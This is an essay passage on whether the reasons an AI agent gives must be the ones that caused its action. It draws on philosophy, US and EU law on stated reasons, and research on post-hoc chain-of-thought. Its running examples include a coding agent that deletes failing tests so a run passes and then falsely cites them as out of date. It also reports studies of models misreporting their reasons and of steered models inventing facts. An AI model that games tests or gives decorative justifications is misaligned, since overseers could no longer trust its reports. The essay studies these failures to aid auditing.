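Kietzmann finds two rivals to Davidson's account in earlier philosophers. One comes from Elizabeth Anscombe, the author of *Intention* (1957). People normally know what they are doing, and why, without observing themselves or inferring it. Anscombe called this practical knowledge. On Kietzmann's reading, the reason for which someone acts is the one, of all the reasons they have, that figures in this knowledge. Anscombe calls practical knowledge "the cause of what it understands", but Kietzmann takes her to mean mainly that it makes the action the kind of action it is.

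Davidson's 1963 essay suggests a reply. Someone who poisons Charles may want both to save him pain and to get him out of the way, and may be wrong about which motive made him do it. The psychologists Nisbett and Wilson later collected experimental evidence that people misreport what influenced them. A follower of Anscombe can answer that a mistaken person doesn't have practical knowledge. But then something has to distinguish knowing one's reason from merely being confident about it, and causation is the obvious candidate. The difficulty is worse with AI agents. The models that Atkinson and colleagues trained could choose well while misreporting the weights behind their choices, so an agent's own account can't establish what it acted on.

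The other rival view, from Georg Henrik von Wright, is that the reason for which someone acts is the one that agrees with their own understanding of the action and best fits their character and biography. Kietzmann adds that Davidson's own theory of interpretation works in much the same way, since an interpreter looks for the reasons that make best sense of a person and never needs to uncover causes.

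A causalist can accept that this is how we find out people's reasons but deny that it is what makes something a person's reason. The two loan programs described earlier decline exactly the same people, but one of them stops once it finds a flagged postcode. An interpreter who relied on fit would have to give the same account of both, although low income contributes to the second applicant's refusal in only one of them. Von Wright might say that there is no further fact to discover about two people with identical histories, but that is harder to say about two programs whose code anyone can read.

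*Actions, Reasons, and Motivational Strength* raises a different objection to Davidson's argument. It holds that when a person acts on one reason rather than another, a causalist can explain this only by adding that the first reason was motivationally stronger, and a non-causalist can add that too. The dispute then depends on which side has the better account of strength, which may well be an open question for people. For an AI agent, the natural measure of a belief's strength is how much the agent's behaviour changes when someone changes the belief, which is a causal measure.

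In a subtler objection, *Action Explanation and Its Presuppositions* (O'Brien, 2018) argues that when people ask for and receive someone's reasons, the rational connection between reason and action explains the action, and they merely presuppose a causal connection. If so, Davidson was wrong to think that explaining an action by reasons is a kind of causal explanation. But this doesn't weaken the causal relevance requirement, and arguably supports it. If the hooverer's neighbour presupposes that the reason she gives him caused her to act, and it didn't, then her answer misleads him even though she never mentioned causes.

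White (2024), in *Action Explanation*, defends an intermediate position, that explanations by reasons are causal but aren't made true by causal relations between a mental item and an action. This would bear on whether we should expect to find a reason at one location in a network. Fritts, in *Reasons Explanations (of Actions) as Structural Explanations*, treats explanations by reasons as structural and takes up Davidson's demand that they connect reasons with what an agent actually does.

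These philosophers disagree about what makes a reason the one a person acted on, but none of them says that a person may cite any good reason they have. On each of their accounts, a decorative reason is not the one acted on. Someone who sides with Anscombe therefore has grounds to reject the word "causal" in the requirement, but hardly any to accept the hooverer's excuse.

### Reasons held in reserve

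A more direct challenge to the idea that justification needs causes relied for decades on Keith Lehrer's story of a superstitious lawyer. The lawyer's client has committed seven murders, and everyone, including the lawyer, wants to believe that he committed an eighth. Tarot cards convince the lawyer that the client is innocent of the eighth. He then finds a complicated but decisive proof of this, which he could never have accepted without the cards. Lehrer thought the lawyer's belief was justified, although the proof doesn't cause it. Alvin Goldman found this unconvincing. Schönherr thinks the case was never going to persuade causalists, because the cards could easily have come out the other way, which makes the lawyer lucky.

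Schönherr looks for cases without that flaw. A reason can be disposed to sustain a belief without currently sustaining it, as a safety net can be ready to catch an acrobat who hasn't fallen. If the person would also give up the belief on losing the reason, then the reason controls the belief. Schönherr argues that if the reason now started to sustain the belief, this would not improve the belief in any way that matters to its justification. So if the belief is justified afterwards, it was justified before, when the reason was causing nothing. Causalists must then stop requiring either that a justified belief rest on its reasons or that this relation be causal.

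Suppose a new loan agent inherits a list of refusals from an old one, along with the file behind each refusal. It would withdraw a refusal if the debts in the file turned out to be a mistake, and restore the refusal if someone deleted it by accident. Meanwhile, it leaves the list alone. Is it entitled to justify a refusal by citing the applicant's debts?

Causalists usually reply that reasons have to explain, and only causes explain. Turri compares a reserve reason to the baseball pitcher Pedro Martinez, who sits in the clubhouse while Curt Schilling wins the game. If Schilling had not pitched, Martinez would have pitched and won, but nobody would cite Martinez to explain the victory.

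That reply seems right about the game but too quick about the loan agent. If the agent would withdraw the refusal on learning that there were no debts, then changing its belief about the debts would change whether the refusal stands. That makes the belief a cause of the refusal's remaining in force, though not of the original decision, in the sense of "cause" that McCain and testers of language models use. So the agent may say "this refusal stands because of your debts" but not "we refused you because of your debts". Much of the disagreement with Schönherr is then about what counts as a cause. The argument also has less force for actions that are over at once. After the coding agent has deleted a test, there is no continuing action for a reason to sustain.

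### A sound argument is sound whoever gives it

Some objectors accept Davidson's account of explanation but deny that it bears on justification. On their view, a justification is an argument that the action was right, and its soundness doesn't depend on where it came from. Schönherr mentions Silva's moral analogy. Torturing babies is wrong whatever the torturer's reasons, so whether an action is permissible doesn't seem to depend on the agent's reasons for it. By the same logic, if the bank's rules required a refusal, the refusal was correct whatever caused the agent to refuse.

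*Black Box Deployed* (Brophy, 2025) makes a version of this argument about language models. Their decisions are spread over billions of parameters. Brophy argues that nobody can locate coherent reasons there, so demanding the true inner reasons is a category error. Brophy proposes treating a model's justifications as public performances and judging them by whether they are intelligible and well founded, along with other criteria such as whether the model behaves acceptably and accepts correction.

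The point about soundness is correct, and it limits what the causal relevance requirement can claim, because a decorative reason may still show that an action was right. But people also use justifications as evidence about the agent, and for that purpose it matters a great deal whether the stated reasons caused the action. Suppose the coding agent deletes all ten failing tests, and three of them happen to be out of date. It can give a sound argument for deleting those three, and a user who saw only those would think the agent careful. Brophy similarly warns that people who mistake an after-the-fact rationalisation for the real reasoning may trust a system wrongly and fail to notice that it is misaligned.

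The claim that an AI agent has no reasons that could be located is also weaker than it looks, because a tester may be able to change a belief even if it is spread over many parameters.

### Justification as a commitment

A third view treats a justification as a commitment, rather than as a report of causes or a free-standing argument. Someone who gives a reason commits themselves to treating it as a reason. If I decline your invitation by saying that I never go out on Sundays, you can fairly complain when you see me in the pub next Sunday, whatever I was thinking when I declined. *What the Basing Relation can Teach Us About the Theory of Justification* applies this idea to epistemology. It links the reasons for which a person holds a belief to the person's commitments, and so to the activity of justifying, which many epistemologists treat as irrelevant to whether a belief is justified.

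*Before Normative and Moral Alignment*, from the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, turns the idea into a standard for AI called causal contract faithfulness. A model gives its rationale as a causal graph, which serves as a public contract about which factors may influence its decisions, which are irrelevant and which arrive too late to use. Readers need not take the graph as a true picture of the world or of the model's inner workings. The model meets the standard if its later decisions, made without access to the graph, follow the contract, allowing for ordinary variation between queries.

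A companion paper, *Do LLMs Follow Their Self-Reported Causal Graphs?*, describes the test. A model first reports a graph for a whole task, such as deciding on admissions or predicting loan defaults. Then, in fresh prompts, the auditors check two things:

- Does the model's prediction stay the same when they change something that the graph implies is irrelevant? If a graph gave marital status no route to default, for instance, changing an applicant's marital status should make no difference.
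- Does the model avoid information that would become available only after the outcome? A record of calls from a debt collector might predict default very well, but a lender deciding on the application couldn't have had it.

The graphs the models reported often placed clear constraints on their predictions, and the predictions frequently violated them. Predictive accuracy, the stability of the reported graph and random variation in the output did not fully explain the violations. *Before Normative and Moral Alignment* adds that neither a larger model nor a reminder of the graph is enough to establish faithfulness.

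The rule against late evidence differs from the causal relevance requirement. If a model reads about the debt collector and predicts default, the record caused the prediction, so the causal relevance requirement would let the model cite it. The contract forbids the model to use the record at all, so even an honest agent can break the contract.

A model can also keep a contract whose graph is biased or false, so keeping the contract does not show that the model is fair. *Before Normative and Moral Alignment* treats this possibility as an advantage, because people can then criticise the graph and know that they are criticising something the model does. It calls an attractive graph that the model ignores "an ornament".

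Commitments can take forms other than graphs. *Do LLMs Follow Their Own Rules?* (Mittal, 2026) audits models against the safety policies they state for themselves, and *Do LLMs Behave as Claimed?* (Shi, Li and colleagues) asks models how they would behave if an input were different. *Walk the Talk?* (2025) measures how closely the causal effects of the concepts in a question match the rate at which a model's explanations mention them. This is closer to the causal relevance requirement because it compares explanations with what influenced the answers, rather than with a commitment.

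A contract audit is attractive because it needs no access to a model's internals, but it can't show whether the model followed its graph in a particular past case. The model might follow the graph in 99 new prompts and still have departed from it in the decision an applicant is complaining about.

### Excuses that turn into reasons

A justification made up after the event can affect what happens next. Someone who snaps at a colleague and explains that he can't stand lateness may feel obliged to be strict about lateness from then on. Similarly, the Stanford Encyclopedia notes that on Ye's account, a person can acquire a belief first and base it on a reason only later.

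A justification that didn't cause an agent's action can still affect its later actions if the agent works in a loop, because it acts on a history that includes its own messages. Suppose a coding agent deletes a failing test only to make the run succeed, then writes that it removed the test because it was out of date. When another test fails, the agent has that sentence in its input, so it may check whether the new test is out of date and keep it if it isn't. *A theory of appropriateness with applications to generative artificial intelligence* (Leibo, Vezhnevets and colleagues, 2024) models human decisions similarly, as completing patterns from earlier states, with conventions persisting through the weight of precedent. If that is roughly right, the reasons people state could also become precedents for what they do later.

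The agent's original justification is still false about the first deletion, though it may be true about the second, so anyone applying the causal relevance requirement has to specify which action they are asking about. A justification in the agent's history may also change its later behavior for the worse, as when the agent invents a bad excuse and then follows it, or it may have no effect. The graph audits found violations that persisted despite reminders. Similarly, when *Breaking the Chain* (2026) edited models' own checklists and rubrics to imply a different correct answer, the models often failed to update their decisions.

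### Which uses need the requirement

The need for a causal relevance requirement is clearest in audits of past decisions. If an applicant suspects that a lender refused her because of where she lives, a sound argument about her income doesn't show whether her address affected the decision. Courts face a similar problem when they ask whether an employer's stated reason is a pretext.

Someone predicting an agent's future decisions should care whether its stated reasons will govern them, which a contract audit tests directly. Knowing what caused a past decision helps only so far as the same causes will operate again. An invented reason that the agent now follows would therefore be more useful for prediction than one that caused the past decision but that the agent has since dropped.

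The causal relevance requirement is unnecessary for checking a proof. If each step follows from the ones before, the theorem is true, even if the model guessed the result and worked backwards. The same is true of any justification that people can check in full without relying on the agent.

The evidence an agent needs depends on what it is trying to persuade the user of. To persuade a user that deleting a test was a good idea, the agent only needs to show that the test was out of date, which the user can check in the code. But that fact is little help to a user deciding whether to let the agent work unsupervised on another project. That user needs to know whether the agent would have kept the test if it had been up to date.

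## Legal duties to give the actual reasons

Courts and regulators have long dealt with officials, lenders and employers who act for one reason and give another. Their rules cover details that a general principle leaves open, such as when a decision-maker must state its reasons, how many it must give and what counts as proof.

### Reasons given at the time

Between 1937 and 1940, the managers of a US utility holding company bought 12,407 of its preferred shares while seeking approval from the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) to reorganise it. Under their plan, those shares would have become more than 10% of the new company's common stock. The SEC found that the managers had bought openly and at a fair price, but still made them surrender the shares for what they had paid plus 4% interest. The reason it gave was that courts restrict trustees from trading in property they hold for others,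 and that the same principle applied to managers.

The Supreme Court's *Securities and Exchange Commission v. Chenery Corporation* (1943) rejected that ground, because courts had never barred managers from trading merely for being managers. The SEC's lawyers also offered a better argument: the SEC knew from long experience that managers control the timing of a reorganisation, which gives them a dangerous advantage. The Court accepted that the SEC could have acted for this reason but found that it hadn't, and judged the order only on the grounds the SEC had relied on when it acted.

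Under *Chenery*, a court may uphold an agency's decision only on the grounds the agency gave. The Supreme Court explained that Congress had entrusted the judgment to the agency, so a court that supplied its own reason would be making the agency's decision for it. By contrast, *The Constitutional Foundations of Chenery* (Stack, 2007) points out that courts regularly uphold laws on grounds that Congress never stated, and that an appeal court may affirm a judgment that rests on the wrong reasons.

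Justice Black dissented. He thought the SEC's reasons were already clear enough and doubted that more words would add anything. The outcome gave his doubt some support, because the SEC reconsidered the case and again ruled against the managers, this time based on the policies in the statute. The Court upheld that decision in 1947 in a second case, *SEC v. Chenery Corp.*

An AI agent under a *Chenery* rule would have to record its reasons when it acted, and reviewers would judge the act on those reasons alone. If a coding agent deleted a test as out of date and the test turned out to be current, the agent could not then defend the deletion by saying that the test was a duplicate. Reviewers would need a dated log that the agent can't edit.

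But the rule doesn't require anyone to show that the recorded reason caused the act, so a reason that had no influence on the act still passes if the agent writes it down in time. The rule can also exclude a real cause. If the SEC's experience had led it to act in 1941, the Court would still have ignored that experience, because the SEC hadn't cited it.

### A contrived reason for a reasonable decision

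In March 2018 the US Secretary of Commerce, Wilbur Ross, announced that the 2020 census would ask people whether they were citizens. He said the Department of Justice had requested the question to get better data for enforcing the Voting Rights Act, which protects minority voters. Several states and other groups sued, and the case reached the Supreme Court as *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019).

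The Court found the decision itself reasonable. The Census Bureau had recommended using existing government records instead, but these were missing for about 10% of people. Without a citizenship question, the Bureau would have had to estimate the citizenship of 35 million people, compared with 13.8 million if it asked. The Bureau also predicted that the question would cut responses from noncitizen households by 5.1%, but it couldn't rule out other explanations for the pattern behind that prediction. The Court held that weighing these risks was the Secretary's job.

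More than 12,000 pages of internal documents, however, told a different story about how he had reached the decision:

- About a week after taking office in early 2017, the Secretary began taking steps to bring back the question. Nothing in the documents suggested that he had the Voting Rights Act in mind.
- His policy director didn't know why he wanted the question, but saw it as his own job to "find the best rationale".
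- The director tried to get a request for the data from the Department of Homeland Security and from the immigration courts' office at the Department of Justice. Neither enforces the Voting Rights Act.
- Commerce staff then suggested the Justice Department's Civil Rights Division, which showed interest only after the Secretary contacted the Attorney General himself.
- Commerce staff and advisers contributed heavily to the letter that made the request. After sending it, the Justice Department declined to discuss other ways of getting the data.

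The Court concluded by five votes to four that the stated reason "seems to have been contrived", and it sent the decision back to the department. Chief Justice Roberts was the only justice in the majority both in finding the decision reasonable and in finding that the reason given for it was not genuine. The Court never established the real reason, so it seems that one can show a stated reason is not genuine without identifying the real one.

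The Court accepted that officials may come into office with a policy in mind and ask their lawyers to find support for it, and that they may have unstated political reasons alongside the stated one. This case was unusual because the only stated reason appeared to have played no real part in the decision.

Even so, the order of events doesn't prove that the request had no causal role. The Secretary's staff spent months looking for a department to request the data, which suggests that they thought they needed a request. If so, the Justice Department's letter may have been a but-for cause of the decision, much as a permit is of a building. The evidence counts against the more specific claim that the Secretary wanted the question in order to help enforce the Voting Rights Act.

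Justice Thomas, joined by two others, dissented from this part of the Supreme Court's ruling. He argued that if an agency's stated reason is adequate, the law doesn't let a court strike down the decision just because the agency also had other reasons. The relevant statute requires courts to review the agency's record and doesn't mention pretext. He added that opponents can accuse officials of bad motives over almost any important policy, so courts that entertained such accusations would face endless demands for documents and testimony. He thought pretext could matter, if at all, only where the stated reason "did not factor at all into the decision", and that the evidence fell far short of showing this.

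His exception is close to the causal relevance requirement, since it may rule out a reason that contributed nothing to the decision but accepts one that contributed alongside others. Much of the disagreement was therefore about proof and how far judges should intrude on another branch of government.

Those concerns are weaker for AI agents. The program can keep every draft and tool call, so a reviewer can learn what an agent did without questioning anyone under oath. Suppose the coding agent's log shows that it decided to delete a failing test, then looked for evidence that the test was a duplicate or unreliable, found none, and finally settled on "out of date". A reviewer could reasonably reject that justification even if the test was out of date. A log with no sign of such a search would prove much less, since an agent may settle on an action without writing anything down.

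### Reasons for refusing credit

US credit law comes closer to a causal relevance requirement. A lender that refuses an application must give the applicant specific reasons or tell the applicant how to get them. Regulation B, as quoted by BankersOnline, requires these to be the principal reasons for the refusal. It isn't enough to say that the applicant failed the lender's internal standards or scored too low.

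The US regulator for consumer lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), adds in its official commentary, *Comment for 1002.9*, that the reasons must "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored". On its own, "considered" is a weak test. If the hypothetical loan agent always runs both of its checks, it considers every applicant's income, even when the income makes no difference to the result.

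Under Regulation B, the lender may not leave out any principal reason for the refusal. The agent told the loan applicant about his income and debt, but not his flagged postcode. That answer satisfied the causal relevance requirement, but the applicant would still have a good complaint under the regulation.

The commentary also says that if a lender scores an application and then has a person review it, the stated reasons must come from the stage the applicant failed, even if the other stage used some of the same facts. If a single fact triggers an automatic refusal, the lender must disclose that fact. A lender whose program rejects an application as soon as it finds a flagged postcode must therefore cite the postcode.

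Lenders must give the real reason even if the applicant can't see what it has to do with repaying a loan. The commentary's example is "age of automobile". Under an appendix to the regulation, which CustomsMobile reproduces, a lender can't tick the closest reason on a sample form if that wasn't the factor it used. But a lender needn't explain how or why a factor counted against the applicant, so the rules require an accurate list of causes with hardly any justification.

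For scoring systems, the commentary suggests that lenders can identify the principal reasons by comparing the applicant's points on each factor with the average for people who narrowly passed. The lender then cites the factors with the largest shortfalls. Suppose the pass mark is 600 and an applicant scores 565, with shortfalls of 25 points for income, 20 for length of residence and 5 for debt. Raising her income points to the average would bring her to 590, and raising her residence points would bring her to 585, so neither change alone would get her the loan. Both together would bring her to 610. The lender would cite income and residence as the principal reasons, although neither passes the but-for test.

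This works because the points add up. In a more complex model, the effect of income may depend on debt, account age and many other factors, so there may be no fixed number of points for income. The regulation accepts any method whose results are substantially similar to those of the methods it describes, but it is unclear what "similar" means for a model without points. A lender using a language model would at least need to vary the facts in the application and rerun the decision. Asking the model to list its main reasons would not be enough, since the list might not match the factors that affected the result.

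The CFPB addressed complex models in *Consumer Financial Protection Circular 2022-03* (2022). According to Krieg DeVault's *CFPB Withdraws 67 Guidance Documents*, the circular held lenders that used AI in any part of a credit decision to the same duty to give reasons. Circular 2023-03 covered the proper use of the sample forms.

According to the CFPB's *Withdrawn Guidance*, the agency withdrew both circulars on 12 May 2025, the date of its general notice, *Interpretive Rules, Policy Statements, and Advisory Opinions; Withdrawal* (2025). Lenders now have less official guidance about AI, but they still have to give the actual reasons, because the regulation and its commentary remained in place in August 2026 and contain no exception for complicated models.

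### Explanations under EU law

In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a woman known in court papers as CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet had found that she couldn't be relied on to pay. When she asked how Dun & Bradstreet had reached that result, it told her that it had given equal weight to certain data about her. It also supplied a score that suggested her credit was very good, which seemed to contradict the decision.

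An Austrian court asked the Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, what CK was entitled to know. *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025) held that the General Data Protection Regulation, the EU's main privacy law, gives people a right to an explanation of the "procedure and principles actually applied" to their data. This right covers decisions made solely by automated means that have legal or similarly significant effects. If the profiling result that led to the refusal differed from the one CK received, Dun & Bradstreet had to explain how it had reached the result that led to the refusal.

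The company could not meet this duty just by handing over a formula or describing every step of the computation, because neither would be concise and intelligible. The Court suggested that it might be enough to tell CK how far changes in his or her personal data would have changed the result. Such an explanation applies the but-for test, so the loan applicant with three marks against him would learn only that no single change would have helped. He needs to hear about combinations of changes, such as a new postcode together with a higher income.

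An expert appointed by the Austrian court had said that CK could check whether the explanation was accurate only if she had the formula, the values assigned to her and a list of other people's scores over a year. Dun & Bradstreet objected that its methods were trade secrets. The Court of Justice ruled that a company making this objection must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. This procedure would suit AI agents quite well. A bank might reasonably refuse to publish its model, but a regulator with access to it could check the bank's explanation directly by changing an applicant's data.

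The EU's AI Act adds a right to an explanation that also covers decisions in which people take part. Under Article 86, someone harmed by a significant decision based on the output of certain high-risk AI systems can ask the organisation using the system for an explanation. The explanation must cover the system's role in the decision-making procedure and "the main elements of the decision taken". If a loan officer reads an agent's recommendation and then refuses the loan, the agent can't explain its own role, because it has no information about how the officer used its advice. The officer's notes, or records of how often officers overrule the agent, would be better evidence.

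It is not entirely clear when people can start using this right. Article 86 was due to apply from 2 August 2026. In July 2026 the EU amended the Act through *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. According to SRD Rechtsanwälte's *Digital Omnibus AI* (2026), the amendment kept that date as the Act's general starting date and postponed only particular duties and types of system. Article 86 therefore appears to apply already. However, it covers only systems on the Act's list of high-risk uses, and Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* reports that the rules for those systems now start on 2 December 2027. An organisation that receives a request before then might well argue that it doesn't have to answer yet.

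### But-for causes and motivating factors

Discrimination law has had to deal with decisions that had more than one sufficient reason. Suppose a woman without the required licence applies for a driving job, and the manager doesn't want to hire women. The manager has both her sex and the missing licence in mind, and would have rejected her for either alone.

She loses under a but-for test, because the manager would also have rejected a man without a licence. But the employer's explanation fails the same test, because the manager would have rejected her even if she had a licence. US courts use the but-for test for age discrimination claims, following *Gross v. FBL Financial Services* (2009), and for claims of retaliation for complaining about discrimination, following *University of Texas Southwestern Medical Center v. Nassar* (2013).

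The but-for test doesn't require a sole cause. If a manager rejects a woman who lacks a licence, but would have hired a man without one or a woman with one, then her sex and the missing licence are both but-for causes, and she wins her discrimination claim.

For discrimination by race, colour, religion, sex or national origin, Congress adopted a different rule in 1991. A plaintiff need only show that the characteristic was a motivating factor, even if other factors also motivated the decision. The employer can then try to prove that it would have made the same decision anyway. If it succeeds, it avoids damages and doesn't have to hire the plaintiff, but it has still broken the law. A court can order it to change its practices and pay the plaintiff's legal fees.

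This two-stage rule seems the better model for AI agents because it separates two questions that the but-for test treats as one. The first is whether a reason played a part in the decision, which determines whether the agent may cite it. The second is whether the outcome would have been different without that reason, which helps determine what the rejected person is owed. The motivating-factor test gives roughly the same answers as the formal definition of causation that counts part of a cause as a cause.

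A motivating factor is harder to prove. If a hiring agent rejected the woman, a tester who changed only her sex would see no difference, because the applicant would still lack a licence. The tester would first have to give her a licence and then change her sex. If the agent now hires the man and rejects the woman, her sex can decide the outcome. But this doesn't show that her sex played a part in the original rejection, since the agent may have stopped at the missing licence. To settle that, the tester would need a record of which checks ran, or evidence from inside the model.

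People who sue employers can't rerun the decision, so they rely on rougher comparisons, such as a man without a licence who got the job. They also point to explanations that change over time or turn out to be false. In *Reeves v. Sanderson Plumbing Products* (2000), the Supreme Court held that a jury may infer discrimination from the plaintiff's initial evidence of discrimination combined with evidence that the employer's explanation was false. This inference makes sense for people, who usually have some motive for hiding their reasons.

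By itself, a false explanation for a hiring decision is weaker evidence of discrimination when it comes from a language model than when it comes from a manager, because a model can produce a plausible but irrelevant reason even when there is no discriminatory reason to conceal. The false explanation is still a good reason to test the hiring agent for bias, much as one might replace the authority a model cites for a legal verdict to see whether the verdict changes.

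## Coming before an action and causing it

A dated log shows whether an agent wrote its reason before or after it acted. A reviewer applying the *Chenery* rule needs to know that, but it doesn't settle whether the reason produced the act. Three orders can come apart:

- The order of writing is the order in which reasons and actions appear in the record.
- The order of settling is the order in which the agent's choices stop changing.
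- The order of causing runs from whatever produced the act to the act itself.

If the coding agent writes that a test is out of date and then deletes it, it may have decided on the deletion as soon as it read the request. In that case, it wrote the sentence before the act but after the decision. The loan agent may mention a flagged postcode only after refusing an applicant, but that sentence may still report an earlier belief that caused the refusal.

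A model that settles on an answer internally before it writes the reasoning has pre-committed to that answer. Researchers can't detect this from the text alone, so they examine the model's internal activity, or interrupt the model and make it answer early.

### Reading an answer before the reasoning

In *Post-Hoc Reasoning in Chain of Thought*, Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso (2026) looked for pre-commitment in five small chat models, with 1.5 to 9 billion parameters, from the Gemma 2 and Qwen 2.5 families. The models answered four kinds of two-choice question. Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:", and the researchers examined the model's internal activity at the final colon, before it had written any reasoning.

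They used a linear probe, a simple formula for reading one piece of information from a network's activity. At any one layer of the network, that activity is a long list of numbers. The method works as follows:

1. Run the model on 500 questions, recording its activity at the colon and the answer it eventually gives.
2. Average the activity over the runs that ended in "yes", and separately over the runs that ended in "no".
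3. Subtract the "no" average from the "yes" average, which gives a direction pointing from "no" towards "yes".
4. On new questions, measure how closely the activity at the colon lines up with that direction.

The probe's score, called AUC, is the chance that it ranks a random "yes" run above a random "no" run. Guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect probe scores 1. Averaged over the five models, the results were:

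| Task | Probe score before any reasoning | Gain in accuracy from reasoning |
|---|---|---|
| Spotting anachronisms | 0.996 | 1.2 points |
| Judging whether behaviour is acceptable | 0.996 | −0.2 points |
| Judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible | 0.910 | 9.4 points |
| Logical deduction | 0.748 | 9.7 points |

On the first two tasks, the probe predicted the answer almost perfectly, and the reasoning hardly helped. In logical deduction, the models seem to have worked out more of the answer as they wrote. The sports questions fit this pattern less neatly, because the probe did well but reasoning helped almost as much as it did in logical deduction.

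### Steering the answer

A probe can predict a model's answer from activity that plays no part in producing it. To test for a causal role, Cox and colleagues used steering. They multiplied the probe's direction by a chosen strength and added the result to the model's activity at every token it generated. For comparison, they added equally large vectors in random directions at right angles to the probe's.

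Pushing the model along the probe's direction flipped more answers than pushing it in random directions, in every combination of model and task. This comparison matters more than the raw flip rate because a strong enough push in any direction damages the model, and a model that is only guessing between two answers will change about half of them. The difference was clearest in the two largest models, which resisted random pushes better. Steering changed few answers in the one reasoning model the researchers tried.

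When steering produced a wrong answer, another model classified the reasoning before it. Sometimes the steered model had invented a premise. In one sports question, it wrote that Lionel Messi is a basketball player, then gave the answer this would support. In other cases, it stated true premises but drew a conclusion that didn't follow. A considerable share of the reasoning had both faults, and that share grew as the steering became stronger.

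The two faults have different implications for the causal relevance requirement. If the premises stay true and the answer changes anyway, the answer evidently didn't come from the premises. An invented premise is harder to interpret, because the push may have produced the false belief about Messi, which then produced the answer. In that case, the stated reason is false but causally relevant.

Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, applied the same approach to a decision agents often make, whether to call a tool. They studied two reasoning models, Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B, on two benchmarks. Before the first reasoning token, their probes scored above 0.90 for every pairing of model and benchmark. At the strongest setting, steering reversed between 11% and 79% of decisions, depending on the model, the benchmark and whether the steering pushed toward or away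 from a tool call. Steering with a direction taken from an unrelated true-or-false task did not reverse any decisions.

In one example, a user asks Qwen3-4B to play "Baby Shark", but the only available tool sets the volume. Normally the model explains that it can't play the song. When steered towards calling a tool, it reasons that the user must want the volume tool and sets the volume to 100. On one benchmark, two AI judges agreed on how to classify 58 cases in which steering made this model call a tool. In 53 of them, the model had made up facts, settings or wishes of the user.

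Both experiments share a weakness in that the push continued while the models reasoned and answered. Cox and colleagues acknowledge that the push may have acted partly on the final answer tokens. The results show that a direction found before the reasoning can influence the decision, but not that the decision was already fixed at that point. A cleaner test would push only at the last token of the prompt.

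The tool-call probes may also have detected features of the prompt rather than a decision. Some prompts offered no tools, which was enough to predict the outcome. *Why2Speak* (2026), which studies models that can act or abstain, used a predictor given only the text as a control, and it scored 0.63. A probe on the model's activity scored only slightly higher through the first three-quarters of the reasoning (0.64 to 0.68), then reached 0.98 at the end. The decision seems to have formed late in that setting.

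### Reasoning that continues after the answer

*Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compares three ways of predicting a model's final answer partway through its reasoning: using a probe, forcing the model to answer immediately, and asking a second model to judge from the text alone. On MMLU-Redux, which has mostly factual questions, the first two methods predicted DeepSeek-R1's answer long before the text revealed it. On GPQA-Diamond, which has graduate-level science questions, all three methods improved at about the same pace.

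They call reasoning performative when the model keeps deliberating in writing without revealing that it is already confident. They measure this as the difference between how fast the probe and the text reader improve. For DeepSeek-R1, the difference was 0.417 on the factual questions and 0.012 on the science questions. For GPT-OSS 120B, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so the harder science questions reduced performative reasoning in that model without removing it. On one history question, the probe gave DeepSeek-R1's eventual answer a probability above 90% from the start, yet the model wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times.

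Li, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning Traces Become Performative*, compared when a model commits to the correct answer with when that answer appears in its text, using nine models and seven benchmarks. At the end of each step, they passed the model's internal activity through its output layer to get the probability it gave the correct answer, and counted the model as committed if this exceeded 0.3. They then checked whether the correct answer had appeared in the text so far. The two measures agreed on 61.9% of steps on average, ranging from 4% to 92% across individual models and benchmarks.

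That figure is easy to misread. A step counts as agreement if neither measure has reached the correct answer, so a model that never finds the answer can score well. The internal measure also tracks the probability of the answer as a word, which may stay low until the model is about to write it. In one mathematics problem, the measured probability was still zero when a model derived a lower bound of 16, although that derivation almost certainly contributed to the answer. The probability rose to 1 at the next step, where the model wrote that the minimum was 16.

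In 58.0% of the mismatches that Li and colleagues classified, the probability of the correct answer barely moved during the step. They call these "confabulated steps", although the text need not contain anything false. Cutting the reasoning off at such a step gave accuracy 7.8 points higher than cutting it at a random step, which suggests that much of the later text was unnecessary. On the hardest mathematics and science benchmarks, however, cutting there was no better than cutting at a nearby step.

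Sometimes the internal probability jumped although the text showed no new answer. They took this for hidden computation that the model still needed, so they predicted that cutting the reasoning there would reduce accuracy. Instead, it raised accuracy by 4.6 points compared with a nearby cut and 16.1 points compared with a random one. They now think that a jump marks the moment when the model finishes settling on its answer. A follow-up on 73 cases supports this, because cutting just after the jump worked better than cutting just before it.

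Scalena, Candussio and colleagues (2026) found in *Beyond the Commitment Boundary* that a single sentence often produced most of a model's confidence in its answer. This sentence came 13–23% of the way through the reasoning in Gemma 4 26B and 43–68% in gpt-oss-20b. They describe the text after it as having little or no influence. That seems too strong, because when they altered half of the numbers in the later text, gpt-oss-20b changed its answer in 28% of runs. The earlier text did have more influence, since altering half of its numbers changed the answer in 73% of runs.

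### Early answers that change

In these studies, an answer counts as settled from the point after which it no longer changes, which can only be identified by looking back from the end. The answer may still have been open to change at that point. By the same measure, a football team that scores in the 20th minute and never loses its lead has settled the match in that minute, although it could still have lost.

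Boppana and colleagues describe a case in which DeepSeek-R1 overturned an early answer. The model was asked what a line of code prints in Python 3, but from the start it favoured the answer that is right for Python 2. The probe's confidence in that answer reached 90% after the model had considered each option. At step 38 the model identified the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe moved to another answer. Changes of mind in the text were about twice as common per step in responses where the probe was not highly confident throughout, so they often reflect real uncertainty.

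In *The belief-action gap in language model agents*, researchers repeatedly interrupted gpt-oss-20b as it reasoned about its next move in a grid world and forced it to choose. Its preferred move changed six times on average before settling, typically about halfway through the reasoning. In 99.87% of the 753 decisions where the text announced a choice, the preference had settled before the announcement. In those cases the announcement came too late to cause the choice, but the earlier reasoning may well have caused it. When the researchers transplanted reasoning from one decision into another, the forced moves followed the transplanted text.

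Even an answer that a probe can predict almost perfectly may be easy to overturn. On the anachronism questions, where probes scored 0.996, Cox and colleagues replaced the models' reasoning with misleading reasoning, and every model changed more than half of its answers. This is possible because, as *How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) explains, a probe may find an answer in a model's activity that the model's output mechanism doesn't yet favor, or that later computation will replace.

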